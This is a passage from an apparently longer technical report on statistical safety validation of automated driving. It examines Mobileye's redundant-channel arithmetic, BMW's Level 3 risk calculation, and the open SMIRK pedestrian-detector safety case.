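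But 10,000 hours times 10,000 hours is 100 million square hours. To get a rate, one also has to know how long a failure lasts. Suppose the channels fail independently at rates λ₁ and λ₂ per hour, and the failures last τ₁ and τ₂ hours on average. A joint failure can begin in two ways. The first channel may fail while the second is already down, which happens λ₁ × λ₂τ₂ times an hour, or the second may fail while the first is down, λ₂ × λ₁τ₁ times an hour. Together that makes

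joint failures per hour = λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂),

as long as each channel is down only a small part of the time. Weast's result holds if the two durations add up to exactly one hour. If each failure lasts a second, the channels coincide once in 180 billion hours, so the claim is far too cautious. If mud or a bad calibration disables a channel for ten hours at a time, they coincide once in five million hours, which falls short of Weast's own target of ten million.

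When failures are short, they rarely overlap by coincidence, so nearly all the risk comes from shared causes. The table shows this for two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours.

| Share of each channel's failures that also affect the other | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| None (independent, one second each) | 180 billion hours |
| 0.01% | 100 million hours |
| 0.1% | 10 million hours |
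| 1% | 1 million hours |
| 20% | 50,000 hours |
| 100% | 10,000 hours |

If each channel fails once per 10,000 hours, the car can reach 100 million hours between failures only if the channels share no more than one failure in 10,000. The target of ten million hours allows only one in 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the channels meet this lower target would take about 3,000 failures of one channel, none of them shared by the other. Collecting those failures would take 30 million hours of driving, as long as testing the complete car, so testing the channels separately would save no driving. Engineers could instead count milder errors, such as every object that a channel overlooks for a second, which are much more frequent. They would then have to argue that dangerous errors overlap no more than mild ones do.

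Brad Templeton, who writes on self-driving cars, made the basic objection in a January 2022 column, available as Smartlab's *MobilEye, an Intel*. He wrote that if each channel fails once in 10,000 miles, the pair will fail far more often than once in 100 million miles, because their errors are not entirely independent. Shashua conceded that the intervals don't simply multiply but expected something "much, much better" than either channel alone. That position is reasonable but much weaker than the published arithmetic. Mobileye still says on its website that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities of missing it.

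Templeton also pointed out that the car has only one planner, however many sensing channels it has, and that a car that brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle will brake for the false obstacles of both. The next table compares three ways of combining sensors, assuming that errors are independent and that each sensor has a small probability p of each kind of error.

| Rule for braking | Probability of a miss | Probability of a ghost |
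|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | p² | about 2p |
| Any of three sensors | p³ | about 3p |
| At least two of three sensors | about 3p² | about 3p² |

Weast treats ghosts, or false detections, mainly as a comfort problem, because unnecessary braking causes no crash if other drivers keep a safe distance. But the same paper notes that human drivers often follow too closely. Ghosts can therefore cause crashes, so the 2017 bound, which counts both ghosts and misses, is the better guide.

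Templeton also asked why two separate systems should beat one that fuses all its sensors, apart from letting two teams work without coordinating. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz answer with an artificial learning problem in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. Three sensors each give the wrong answer independently with probability ε, and the third is much harder to learn from. If engineers train a network for each sensor and take a majority vote, the error falls to the order of ε². A single network trained on all three quickly learns to use the easy sensors, but its error then stays at about ε for 1/ε times as long as the hard sensor would take to learn alone. The example identifies a real difficulty in training, but it assumes independent errors, so it is not evidence that real channels have them.

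### When the same scenes are hard for both

Two channels can share failures without sharing any hardware, as in the earlier example of heavy spray. Suppose 1% of scenes are hard, and each channel misses 1% of the objects in them and none elsewhere. Each channel's average miss rate is then 10⁻⁴, and multiplying the averages gives a joint rate of 10⁻⁸. But all the misses happen in the hard scenes, so even if the channels' errors there are independent, the joint rate is

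0.01 × 0.01² = 10⁻⁶,

which is 100 times higher. In the terms of the 2017 paper, c is 100. To bring the joint rate down to 10⁻⁸, engineers would have to make each channel ten times better.

Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general rule for software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). If difficulty varies from one input to another in the same way for two programs, then

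P(both fail) = (average failure probability)² + variance of the failure probability.

The variance is never negative, so such programs can't do better than independence, and they match it only if every input is equally hard. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989) extended the rule to programs for which different inputs are hard. The extended rule replaces the variance with a covariance, which can be negative. In the example, if the camera's hard scenes were never hard for radar and lidar, the two channels would have no joint misses. This is the strongest theoretical support for using different kinds of sensor, but engineers have to measure which scenes are hard for each channel, because the averages don't contain that information.

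### Experiments with independent versions

The classic test of independence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), by Knight and Leveson. Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed.

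However, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. On two of these inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. Separate teams are therefore not enough to make errors independent, though running several versions can still be worthwhile.

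Mobileye could fairly reply that its channels receive different data, whereas the 27 programs all received the same data. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic tested a case closer to Mobileye's in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021). They trained several neural networks for the same recognition task and measured how often their errors coincided. The errors remained correlated when the networks had separate training data, different architectures and separate training runs, and when the training rewarded independence.

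The researchers then imitated different sensors by giving each network a different two-dimensional view of a three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation more than the other measures did, which supports Mobileye's choice of separate sensors, but not enough to achieve the full saving in test data that independence would allow. Views of a digit only roughly approximate what camera and lidar detect on a wet road, where the true correlation could be lower or higher. Only recordings in which both channels observe the same traffic can establish the correlation for a particular car.

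### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

By 2021 Shashua was aiming for three-way redundancy, with radar good enough to work without lidar. Three systems make majority voting possible again, but only on yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake. If each system places the lane edges slightly differently, there is no majority.

In 2024 Mobileye presented a scheme for such cases called Primary, Guardian, Fallback. The Primary system produces an answer, such as where the lane runs, and the Guardian only checks whether that answer is valid. If it is, the car uses it; otherwise the car uses the answer of a third system, the Fallback. TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a similar division that the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz had proposed earlier, with a separate subsystem for the final decision.

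For yes-or-no questions, the scheme gives the same result as a majority vote. In Mobileye's example, the camera is the Primary, radar the Guardian and lidar the Fallback. If the camera and radar give the same answer about whether to brake, the car follows it. If they differ, the car follows the lidar, whose answer must match one of the other two.

The car ends up with a wrong lane in three situations:

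- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts its answer.
- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects its answer, and the Fallback is wrong too.
- The Primary is right, the Guardian rejects its answer by mistake, and the Fallback is wrong.

Each situation requires two systems to err. If every system errs with probability at most ε and the errors are independent, the total probability is at most 3ε², or three in a million for an ε of one in 1,000. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state this as a theorem, without the factor of three. The theorem extends the vote to a much larger class of decisions but, like the vote, relies on errors being independent. If they are dependent, the bound becomes 3cε², and c may well be high for lanes. At roadworks, old markings beside the new ones can lead the Primary into the wrong lane and also cause the Guardian to accept that lane as valid. An outdated map would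 have the same effect if all three systems relied on it.

Whatever the value of c, the scheme still has the advantage that no single error is enough to put the car in the wrong lane. Mobileye stresses this advantage for what it calls black swans, rare errors that engineers can't easily predict or reproduce. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation* summarises Shashua's argument at the CES trade show in 2025 that a failure should always involve at least two subsystems. Engineers can verify that property from the design, but they need data to determine the failure rate.

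### Reasonable and unreasonable risk

Mobileye's target has changed along with its architecture. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024), a summary of a longer paper, sets two requirements. The average time between failures must be at least as good as in human statistics, and the system must eliminate unreasonable risk, with the developer being open about where it draws the line.

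They argue that the first requirement is not enough, because statistics on human drivers include people who drive drunk or text at the wheel. Society also expects a driver to take care, whatever the average. Mobileye's website gives the example of a residential street lined with parked cars, where a child on a fast electric bike could shoot out at any moment. A car could rule out a collision only by crawling, which no human driver does, so society accepts some of that risk as reasonable. Mobileye wants regulators to define how much risk is reasonable, as they already do in part through speed limits.

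Perception has no such trade-off, since fewer errors are better. Mobileye counts a perception error as a failure only if it inevitably leads to a crash. This definition excludes the harmless misses that Popov and colleagues also discount, but makes the count depend on traffic and the planner as well as the sensors.

The new minimum is far below the old target. In 2020 Shashua said self-driving cars must go 1,000 times as long between accidents as human drivers. On the same assumptions, a fleet of 100,000 robotaxis that only matched his human figure of 50,000 hours would have ten accidents a day. But the lower figure is much easier to prove. A developer could show it for the whole car with 150,000 hours of driving without an accident. Two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours would also meet it even if 20% of their failures were shared, so moderate dependence no longer invalidates the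 argument. The remaining ambition to be far safer than people depends on the second requirement, which has no numerical target.

A failure rate of only once in 10,000 hours is also hard to achieve for each channel. Templeton reported in 2022 that Mobileye was still working towards 1,000 hours between accidents for its whole system, and that the company had published videos of its drives but little data on their performance. Mobileye's schedule has also slipped. Schultz (2021), in *CES 2021*, recorded plans for driverless services in Jerusalem in 2022 and Osaka in 2023. In 2022, when the two channels first drove together in one car, Intel's *Mobileye AVs Now Driving with Full Sensing Suite* announced a robotaxi service in Germany and Israel for later that year. In November 2024, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua still described the commercial use of autonomous vehicles as "on the near horizon".

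## BMW's risk calculation for its traffic-jam driving system

From March 2024, German buyers of a BMW 7 Series could add Personal Pilot L3, a 6,000-euro option that drives the car without supervision, though only in traffic jams. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* describes a system that drives at up to 60 km/h on motorways with separated carriageways, by day or night, while the driver edits emails or watches a video. It uses cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors, a lidar and a detailed map. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car brings itself to a stop.

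Werling and colleagues demonstrate the method behind the system's release on one hazard scenario, in which another vehicle has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the car's path. They made the numbers somewhat less realistic to keep the method clear, so none of the rates below are BMW's own. The example covers the whole calculation, from accident statistics to a first design that misses its target and a change to that design.

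### From accident statistics to an allowed failure rate

The risk acceptance criterion is a positive risk balance, which means the system must cause fewer incidents per hour than human drivers do in the same kind of traffic. This must hold at each of three levels (any injury, severe or fatal injury, and death). Developers can add a safety factor. In the example, human drivers cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, so the limit for severe or fatal injuries is 150 per billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The system's count excludes crashes that other people cause and the car cannot prevent, so the comparison is fair only if the human statistics exclude such crashes too.

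All hazard scenarios together have to fit within this limit. To list them, engineers pair traffic situations with wrong reactions by the car, and at first ignore what might cause those reactions. Rain, for example, makes a late reaction more likely but does not change what happens after one, so it can wait until later. This keeps the list short enough to work through. For a brief scenario, the risk is

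injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × P(wrong reaction) × P(collision) × P(injury).

For a continuous situation, such as following a truck, engineers replace the first two factors with the share of driving time spent in that situation and the number of failures per hour.

Some risks are small enough to accept. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree would fall into the gap between the car and the one in front about six times in a billion hours. Even if the car never reacted and one collision in ten caused a severe injury, this would account for only 0.4% of the limit. Other risks lead engineers to drop a function. For instance, if the planned sensors can't achieve the failure rate that automatic lane changes would need, the car should not change lanes by itself.

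The blocked lane is too dangerous to accept and too common to exclude. The car meets such a vehicle once every 50 hours, or 0.02 times an hour. Without a reaction it always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. The engineers allow this scenario one death per billion hours, which is a tenth of the human rate for all scenarios. The allowed probability of a wrong reaction is then

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

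or one failure in two million encounters. Under ISO 26262 the same hazard is rated ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four levels.

### Three channels and a vote

Showing this for the complete car would take about two million failure-free re-enactments on a test track. Werling and colleagues therefore divide the task between three channels, one each for radar, camera and lidar. Each channel tracks objects and requests emergency braking if a vehicle in the lane is closer than a safety distance that depends on the car's speed. The car brakes when at least two channels request it.

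A separate comfort channel does the normal driving, and the vote takes effect only if that channel doesn't react strongly enough. Safety in this scenario therefore doesn't depend on the complicated software that makes the ride smooth. In the production car's slightly more elaborate version, the comfort channel combines all the sensors, and the car switches to a safe fallback path if at least two of the single-sensor checks find a violation. This is close to Mobileye's Primary, Guardian, Fallback scheme.

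To estimate how often each channel misses the vehicle, the engineers re-enact the scenario 1,000 times, with speeds and positions drawn from fleet data. They then calculate

estimated miss probability = (misses + 1) / (trials + 2).

This Bayesian estimate starts by treating every miss probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one half before any tests. Each trial then shifts the average towards the observed rate. The channels have zero, one and two misses, like the three sensors in the earlier pedestrian example. If the channels fail independently, the vote therefore has the same failure probability, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 22 times the allowed value.

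A misprint hides this shortfall. In the blocked-lane example, Werling and colleagues give the three estimates as about 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000, but the first, 1/1002, is about 1 in 1,000. With the printed values, the vote's failure probability would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which would appear to meet the requirement comfortably.

If three channels each have a miss probability of p, the vote fails with probability 3p², so p must be about 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ to meet the requirement. Estimating p at that level takes about 2,450 trials per channel without a miss, and all three channels can share the same trials. The table compares this with testing the complete system.

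| What the trials must show | Complete system | Each of three independent channels |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian estimate meets the requirement | 2 million | 2,450 |
| 95% confidence that the requirement is met | 6 million | 10,000 |

The second row is stricter because the Bayesian estimate is an average. After a run of trials without a miss, the true miss probability still has a 37% chance of being higher than the estimate. An average is right for calculating expected harm, but a regulator might reasonably want more certainty. The figure of 10,000 includes the correction that Gottschalk and colleagues apply when a claim depends on several subsystems passing their tests.

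Both figures in the last column are valid only if the channels fail independently. BMW's design uses three physical principles and separate training data for each channel to support this assumption, but Gottschalk and colleagues found that their networks' errors were still correlated when only the training data were separate. If the three channels shared even one in 1,000 of their misses, the vote's failure probability would nearly double. The 2,450 trials are far too few to rule this out.

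The channels also share some parts, including the software that estimates where the lane runs. Werling and colleagues neglect this software's errors in the example, reasoning that it has its own redundancy from a camera and a map. Elsewhere, they suppose that it has driven 2,000 hours without a failure, which gives an estimated rate of one failure per 2,000 hours. If each failure lasted ten seconds, one would be under way in about 1.4 of every million encounters. If such a failure made all the channels place the stopped vehicle outside the lane, that rate would be nearly three times the allowance for the whole scenario. The estimate is cautious because no failure has occurred, but 2,000 hours would clearly not justify ignoring the lane software in a real safety case.

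### Why a Bayesian network replaces the fault tree

BMW's engineers still use fault trees for random hardware failures, and Werling and colleagues recommend them for rough estimates early in a project. They give two reasons for using Bayesian networks instead to model perception.

One limitation of a fault tree is that its events are yes-or-no. The engineers describe each channel by its detection distance, the distance at which it first locates the stopped vehicle accurately enough. With a threshold of 25 metres, a fault tree would count a detection at 24 metres as a complete failure, although the car might still stop in time or hit the other vehicle at walking pace. A Bayesian network can keep the distance as a variable.

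The other reason is that failures can share a cause. Radar and lidar both have trouble separating stationary objects from the background, so they may miss the same stopped car. Tracking failures can also be linked to worse injuries, because trucks can be hard to track and are dangerous to hit. If the car loses control of its steering on a slippery road and falls back on stopping, its brakes will also work poorly.

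The engineers build a separate network for each hazard scenario. In the blocked-lane scenario, they measure all three channels on stationary vehicles, so the estimates already include the difficulty stationary objects cause.

### Choosing the factors on a test track

A network that contained every possible influence would need more data than any developer has. Engineers therefore run experiments, called factor screening, to find the few influences that matter. Specialists first list what might affect each sensor. Test drivers then vary those factors on a closed track with dummy targets and record the raw sensor data along with the true positions. When the software changes, the engineers can run the recordings through the new version instead of repeating the drives.

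Werling and colleagues compare two ways of planning the tests. In the first, a team tests a baseline with all four factors at their low values, then raises one factor at a time, with 20 runs per setting and 100 in all. In the second, the team tests all 16 combinations of low and high values six times each, for a total of 96 runs.

| Factor | Low | High | Effect found by changing one factor at a time | Effect found by testing all combinations |
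|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways offset of the stopped vehicle | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | Yes | Yes |
| Angle of the stopped vehicle | 0° | 30° | No | Yes, depending on speed |
| Speed of the approaching car | 8 m/s | 17 m/s | Yes | Yes |
| Rain | 0 mm/h | 3 mm/h | No | No |

The data are artificial, so the correct answer is known. Werling and colleagues generated them from

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + random noise,

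where y is the measured performance and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are offset, angle and speed, each set to −1 for low and +1 for high. Rain has no effect. At low speed, the two terms that contain the angle cancel out, and at high speed they add up to −4x₂. The first plan varied the angle only at low speed, so no number of repetitions would have revealed its effect. The second plan also estimated the effects more precisely, with confidence intervals about a third narrower, because every run provides information about every factor.

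Under one of their rules, engineers should keep a factor with a weak effect, which they would normally drop, if it affects several redundant channels, because a small shared effect can influence the vote more than a large effect on one sensor.

Factor screening can test only the factors that someone has listed. About 100 runs can show what shortens a typical detection distance, but they reveal little about complete misses that happen once in 1,000 encounters, which may have different causes.

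In another example, Werling and colleagues model one sensor's typical detection distance, using the runs in which it detected the vehicle. Even here, the chosen factors explain only about 48% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale), and the model treats the rest as noise. If an unlisted factor caused some of that noise in several channels at once, the simulation would underestimate how often they all detect the vehicle late. Engineers can check for this by comparing the unexplained errors of different channels. Werling and colleagues describe how to model correlated errors, using position and speed errors from the same camera as their example.

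### A simulation of 100,000 encounters

Once the network is complete, a computer draws random encounters from it. Fleet data determine how often each combination of speed, angle and position occurs, and how often the stopped vehicle is a car (72%) or a truck (28%). The computer then draws a detection distance for each channel and calculates what the self-driving car does.

Suppose the car is travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h), brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of half a second, and keeps a margin of one metre for control errors. (The speed, delay and margin are invented.) Its safety distance is

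16² / (2 × 7) + 16 × 0.5 + 1 ≈ 27 m.

If the three channels detect the stopped vehicle at 40, 20 and 12 metres, the first requests braking at 27 metres and the second at 20. The second request decides the vote. The car covers eight metres during the delay and may lose another metre to control error, which leaves 11 metres for braking. It hits the vehicle at

√(16² − 2 × 7 × 11) ≈ 10 m/s,

or 36 km/h. An injury model based on accident data converts the impact speed and the masses of the two vehicles into the probability that someone in either of them is severely hurt or killed.

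This probability averages 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ over 100,000 simulated encounters. At 0.02 encounters per hour, the car would cause 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, or about one every 890,000 hours. The design fails because this rate is more than seven times the limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for all scenarios together.

Most of this risk comes from late detections. The probability that two channels miss the vehicle completely is only 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so even if every such encounter caused a severe injury, they would account for no more than about a fifth of the total. A fault tree that counted only complete misses would have left out the rest, which is the best argument in the example for the extra work of a Bayesian network.

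The simulation has the opposite weakness. Among 100,000 encounters, only about one would involve complete misses by two channels, so the result gives almost no information about those cases. Werling and colleagues give a margin of about 19% either way, but it covers only random sampling error and is valid only if the sample includes enough of the rare failures. Running more encounters would help, and their simple model can easily process millions. With the real driving software in the loop, computing time becomes a problem, so they recommend sampling methods that concentrate on rare events. A larger sample would not correct a mistake in the network, such as a missing link between two sensors.

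### Finding the main source of risk

Engineers use sensitivity analysis to decide what to change, because it shows how much each input contributes to the result. They can plot the injury probability of each simulated encounter against one input at a time, or change a single design setting slightly and rerun the simulation.

In the example's plots, the risk depends mostly on the car's own speed. At higher speeds, the car needs more room to brake and all three channels detect the stopped vehicle later. Speed is therefore a common cause of late detection, and the car can control it. More accurate brake control would hardly reduce the risk.

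Werling and colleagues reject two obvious remedies. The first is to remove debouncing, a filter that makes the software wait until a detection is stable and causes much of the delay at high speed. Without it, the system would produce more ghost detections and more unnecessary emergency braking. The second is to lower the top speed of the whole system, which would make it available too rarely to be of much use to drivers.

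BMW's engineers found in the fleet data that vehicles usually end up between the lanes because traffic in the next lane has backed up. They therefore limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. The car slows down where a blocked lane is likely and keeps its normal speed elsewhere. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so halving the speed cuts the distance to a quarter.

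This fix makes the car safer without a better detector, and engineers could hardly have found it by looking at detection rates alone. Werling and colleagues report that they set the limit so that the total risk stays within the budget, but they don't give the speed difference or the new injury rate. If this scenario may use a tenth of the budget for severe injuries, as it does for deaths, the risk has to fall by a factor of 75. The limit also makes the car depend on measuring the speed of neighbouring traffic, which would need its own error rates.

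A change that reduces risk in one scenario can increase it in others, so engineers have to recalculate the total risk across all scenarios after each change. Werling and colleagues report that the estimated risk usually falls during a project but sometimes rises when real data replace an early assumption.

### Conflicts with the ISO standards

Werling and colleagues also object to the level of acceptable risk built into ISO 26262. The standard doesn't state this level, but they infer from its tables that it is roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for the strictest hardware class. Because the level is fixed, it can be too lax on roads where human drivers have few serious crashes and too strict where they have many. A system's ASIL also tends to rise with the number of hours people use it each year, whereas a per-hour comparison with human drivers doesn't depend on usage. The standard also applies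 the same limit to each hazard regardless of how many there are, although people on the road are exposed to the total risk.

Werling and colleagues would prefer a table that links each ASIL to a failure rate, as IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, does for its own levels. Developers could then choose the acceptable risk separately, and the two kinds of analysis would be easier to combine. The link would be weak for software, however. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that there is no widely accepted way to measure software reliability statistically, so a developer could follow every rule for a given level without knowing whether the code achieves the failure rate listed for it.

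Their most practical complaint is about ASIL decomposition, the rule for splitting a safety requirement between redundant parts built to lower levels. BMW's three channels don't qualify, even though a bug in one of them cannot trigger or prevent emergency braking by itself. The standard requires each part to meet the original safety requirement alone, and no single detector can, because each sometimes misses the vehicle. All three channels therefore have to stay at ASIL B, so redundancy reduces the amount of test data needed but not the development work.

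The rule against decomposition has some justification. If a bug silently disabled one channel, the other two would both have to detect the vehicle. At the miss probabilities the requirement calls for, the system would then fail to trigger emergency braking in about one encounter in 1,200. The redundancy is already needed to compensate for imperfect detectors, so it can't also compensate for bugs. Werling and colleagues propose calculating how software faults and missed detections combine, instead of forbidding decomposition. That would be more precise, but it requires an assumed rate of software faults, which they accept the industry would first have to agree on.

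### What the calculation leaves open

The calculation covers only scenarios that someone has identified. Werling and colleagues know of no method that can guarantee a complete list, even for a system confined to motorway traffic jams. The car may also change the traffic around it, so that scenarios become more or less frequent after its release. They therefore propose monitoring the fleet. In their example, a team reviews every minimal risk manoeuvre around the clock and can switch the system off on a stretch of road where such stops cluster. This reveals only problems that the car detects. If the car misses an obstacle, it will not stop in this way, so the team would need other evidence, such as very late braking or a crash.

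Dependence between rare failures is harder to model. The network can represent shared causes that engineers know about, such as speed or a stationary target. For complete misses, which have the worst consequences and the least data, Werling and colleagues mostly assume independence and use the system's design to justify it. They mention the beta factor and similar models, but note that failures are too rare to estimate their parameters.

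Other researchers are also cautious about replacing road tests with this kind of analysis. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce test driving and found that all of them had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. They also quote a draft standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much road testing as current Level 2 systems. That amount is affordable, but confirming a rate such as 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour would take far more: 20 million hours without a severe injury. The safety argument therefore also has to rely on analysis of the system's parts.

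BMW made the risk calculation easier by choosing a narrow operational design domain. At 60 km/h, a car needs less than a quarter of its braking distance at 130 km/h. Motorways have no crossing traffic and very few pedestrians, and stopping in lane is less hazardous in a traffic jam than in fast traffic. BMWBlog's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026) reports that the system also did not work in rain, in construction zones or in wintry conditions below 3°C, which removed several of the common causes that worry engineers most. A developer could use the same method for city streets but would need many more scenarios, each with its own experiments and network, and the BMW example is no evidence that this would be affordable.

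### The product in 2026

Werling and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that the system was performing within expected norms in customers' cars, but gave no figures. A year later, BMW confirmed that the updated 7 Series would not offer it, saying demand was too low for the option to be profitable. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz had recently paused its own Level 3 system, which worked at up to 95 km/h.

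The redundant hardware behind the safety argument helped make the system hard to sell. In *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (BMWBlog, November 2026), development chief Joachim Post said that Level 3 needs additional sensors, which not every customer will pay for. It also needs backup brakes, steering and power supplies. BMW's Level 2 motorway assistant works at up to 130 km/h and costs 1,450 euros in the iX3 as part of a package, because the driver has to watch the road.

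Low sales also limit how much driving data BMW can use to check its calculation. If 5,000 cars each used the system for 100 hours a year (invented figures), they would take 40 years to accumulate 20 million hours. BMW is still developing Level 3 with Chinese partners, but Post expects Level 3 to remain uncommon and advanced Level 2 systems to become the norm.

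## SMIRK: a published safety case for a learned pedestrian detector

SMIRK is a Swedish research system that brakes for pedestrians. Its code, 185 GB of images, test results and safety case are all public, whereas BMW's engineers published their method but not their real error rates. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues present what they believe is the first fully open safety case for a learned component of a driver-assistance system. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against using it in a real car.

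### How SMIRK decides to brake

A simulated radar tracks objects ahead, and SMIRK calculates how soon the car would hit them. If that time is less than four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a small neural network that finds objects in images. If YOLOv5s reports a pedestrian, a second network, the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, checks whether the detection resembles the training images. A final rule check rejects physically impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

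The car brakes only if every stage accepts the detection. In a fault tree, ghost braking is therefore the output of an AND gate, while a missed pedestrian is the output of an OR gate, because a wrong rejection at any stage can cause a miss.

The OOD detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar object. Because it examines only what the first network has reported, it can remove false detections but can't find pedestrians that network missed. SMIRK switches it off for objects within ten metres, where it proved unreliable. Once the detector rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object in all later images.

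The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

### The six stages of AMLAS

ISO/PAS 8800 now calls for an assurance argument for learned components, but when the project began, researchers had no complete public example to study. The team followed AMLAS, a University of York method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The method has six stages and specifies 34 items of evidence, including documents and data sets.

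| Stage | Claim in SMIRK's safety case | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Pedestrian recognition meets the safety requirements assigned to it | Hazard analysis; descriptions of the system and its domain |
| Requirements | The detailed requirements correctly express the assigned ones | Formal review by the project's partner organisations |
| Data | The images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Generation scripts, code reviews and automated checks |
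| Training | The network and its settings suit the task | Development log; tests on 139,526 images |
| Verification | The network meets its requirements on images its developers never used | Tests by a separate team on 208,884 images |
| Deployment | Recognition still works inside the complete system | Simulated drives; a log of known errors |

AMLAS assumes that the requirements assigned to the learned component are correct. The safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify them, and SMIRK doesn't have one.

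### From one requirement to measurable limits

At vehicle level, SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" rules out missed pedestrians, and the "only if" rules out ghost braking. The hazard analysis rates a miss as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do almost nothing about sudden ghost braking.

The team turned the "if" into a requirement to recognise every pedestrian whom the car would hit within four seconds, and the "only if" into a requirement to reject objects unlike the training data. It then set numerical limits:

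- Within 80 metres, the recognition software must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy, place them within 50 cm of their true position and report no more than one false detection per 1,000 images.
- Within 50 metres, it must miss no more than 7%.
- In 99% of runs of five consecutive images (half a second), it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.
- It must process at least ten images a second.

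It must also work whatever the pedestrian's upright pose, size or appearance.

The 93% comes from an illustrative example in the York guidance. Borg and colleagues first checked that it was feasible for SMIRK and later confirmed it in system tests. They took the four-second threshold from an earlier research system and checked it against braking distances. These are reasonable starting points, but none of the limits comes from an acceptable injury rate. BMW's example instead starts from accident statistics.

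### Data and training

Scripts generated 4,928 short scenes by moving eight simulated people past a stationary camera at different speeds, angles and distances. Another 100 scenes use simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, to represent other objects that might be in the road. The team compared the mix of men, women and children with Swedish accident statistics.

The developers trained the network on two men, one woman and a cylinder. The verification images show a different woman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid. This split is a fairly demanding test of whether the network can detect people it was not trained on, although the background barely changes.

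The developers chose a confidence threshold that met the limit on false detections in their own validation images. On the next set of images, the detector produced about four times the allowed number of false detections, mostly by mistaking cones and spheres for people. That failure is the main argument for the OOD detector.

### Where the verification results fall short

The table shows the results on the verification images.

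| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image runs with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the software was fast enough. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but it fails the one on repeated misses as written. That requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of runs, but the team tested against 3% and measured 2.3%. No other numerical requirement addresses how misses cluster in time.

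Even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%, because the denominator of the 96.1% figure includes images with no pedestrian. A detection counts as false if its box fits the person poorly, so some false detections are of real people. With the OOD detector on, SMIRK rejected every cube and pyramid, and most of the remaining false detections were of distant children, for whom braking would be right.

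The OOD detector removed the false detections but also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 were of the construction worker. By a rough calculation from the published counts, SMIRK missed him in about 9% of images within 50 metres, above the 7% limit. The overall miss rate is within the limit because the OOD detector rarely rejected detections of the woman and the child. Construction workers are part of the operational design domain, so this result is also evidence that SMIRK does not meet the requirement to recognise people whatever their appearance.

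The system performed even worse on pedestrians who were only partly in view. The detector alone missed 16% of those at the edge of the image, and adding the OOD detector raised this to 22%. Borg and colleagues record the weakness in their log of known errors and call it expected. But someone stepping into view close to the car is a dangerous case. The slice hardly affects the average because it contains only 1,031 images.

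Accepting more missed pedestrians in exchange for fewer false detections is defensible for SMIRK because a driver is watching the road. The same trade-off would be much harder to justify in a car without a driver.

### Simulated drives

For the deployment stage, the team ran the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a simple shape, then repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. It avoided a collision in 23 of the original 25 pedestrian scenarios.

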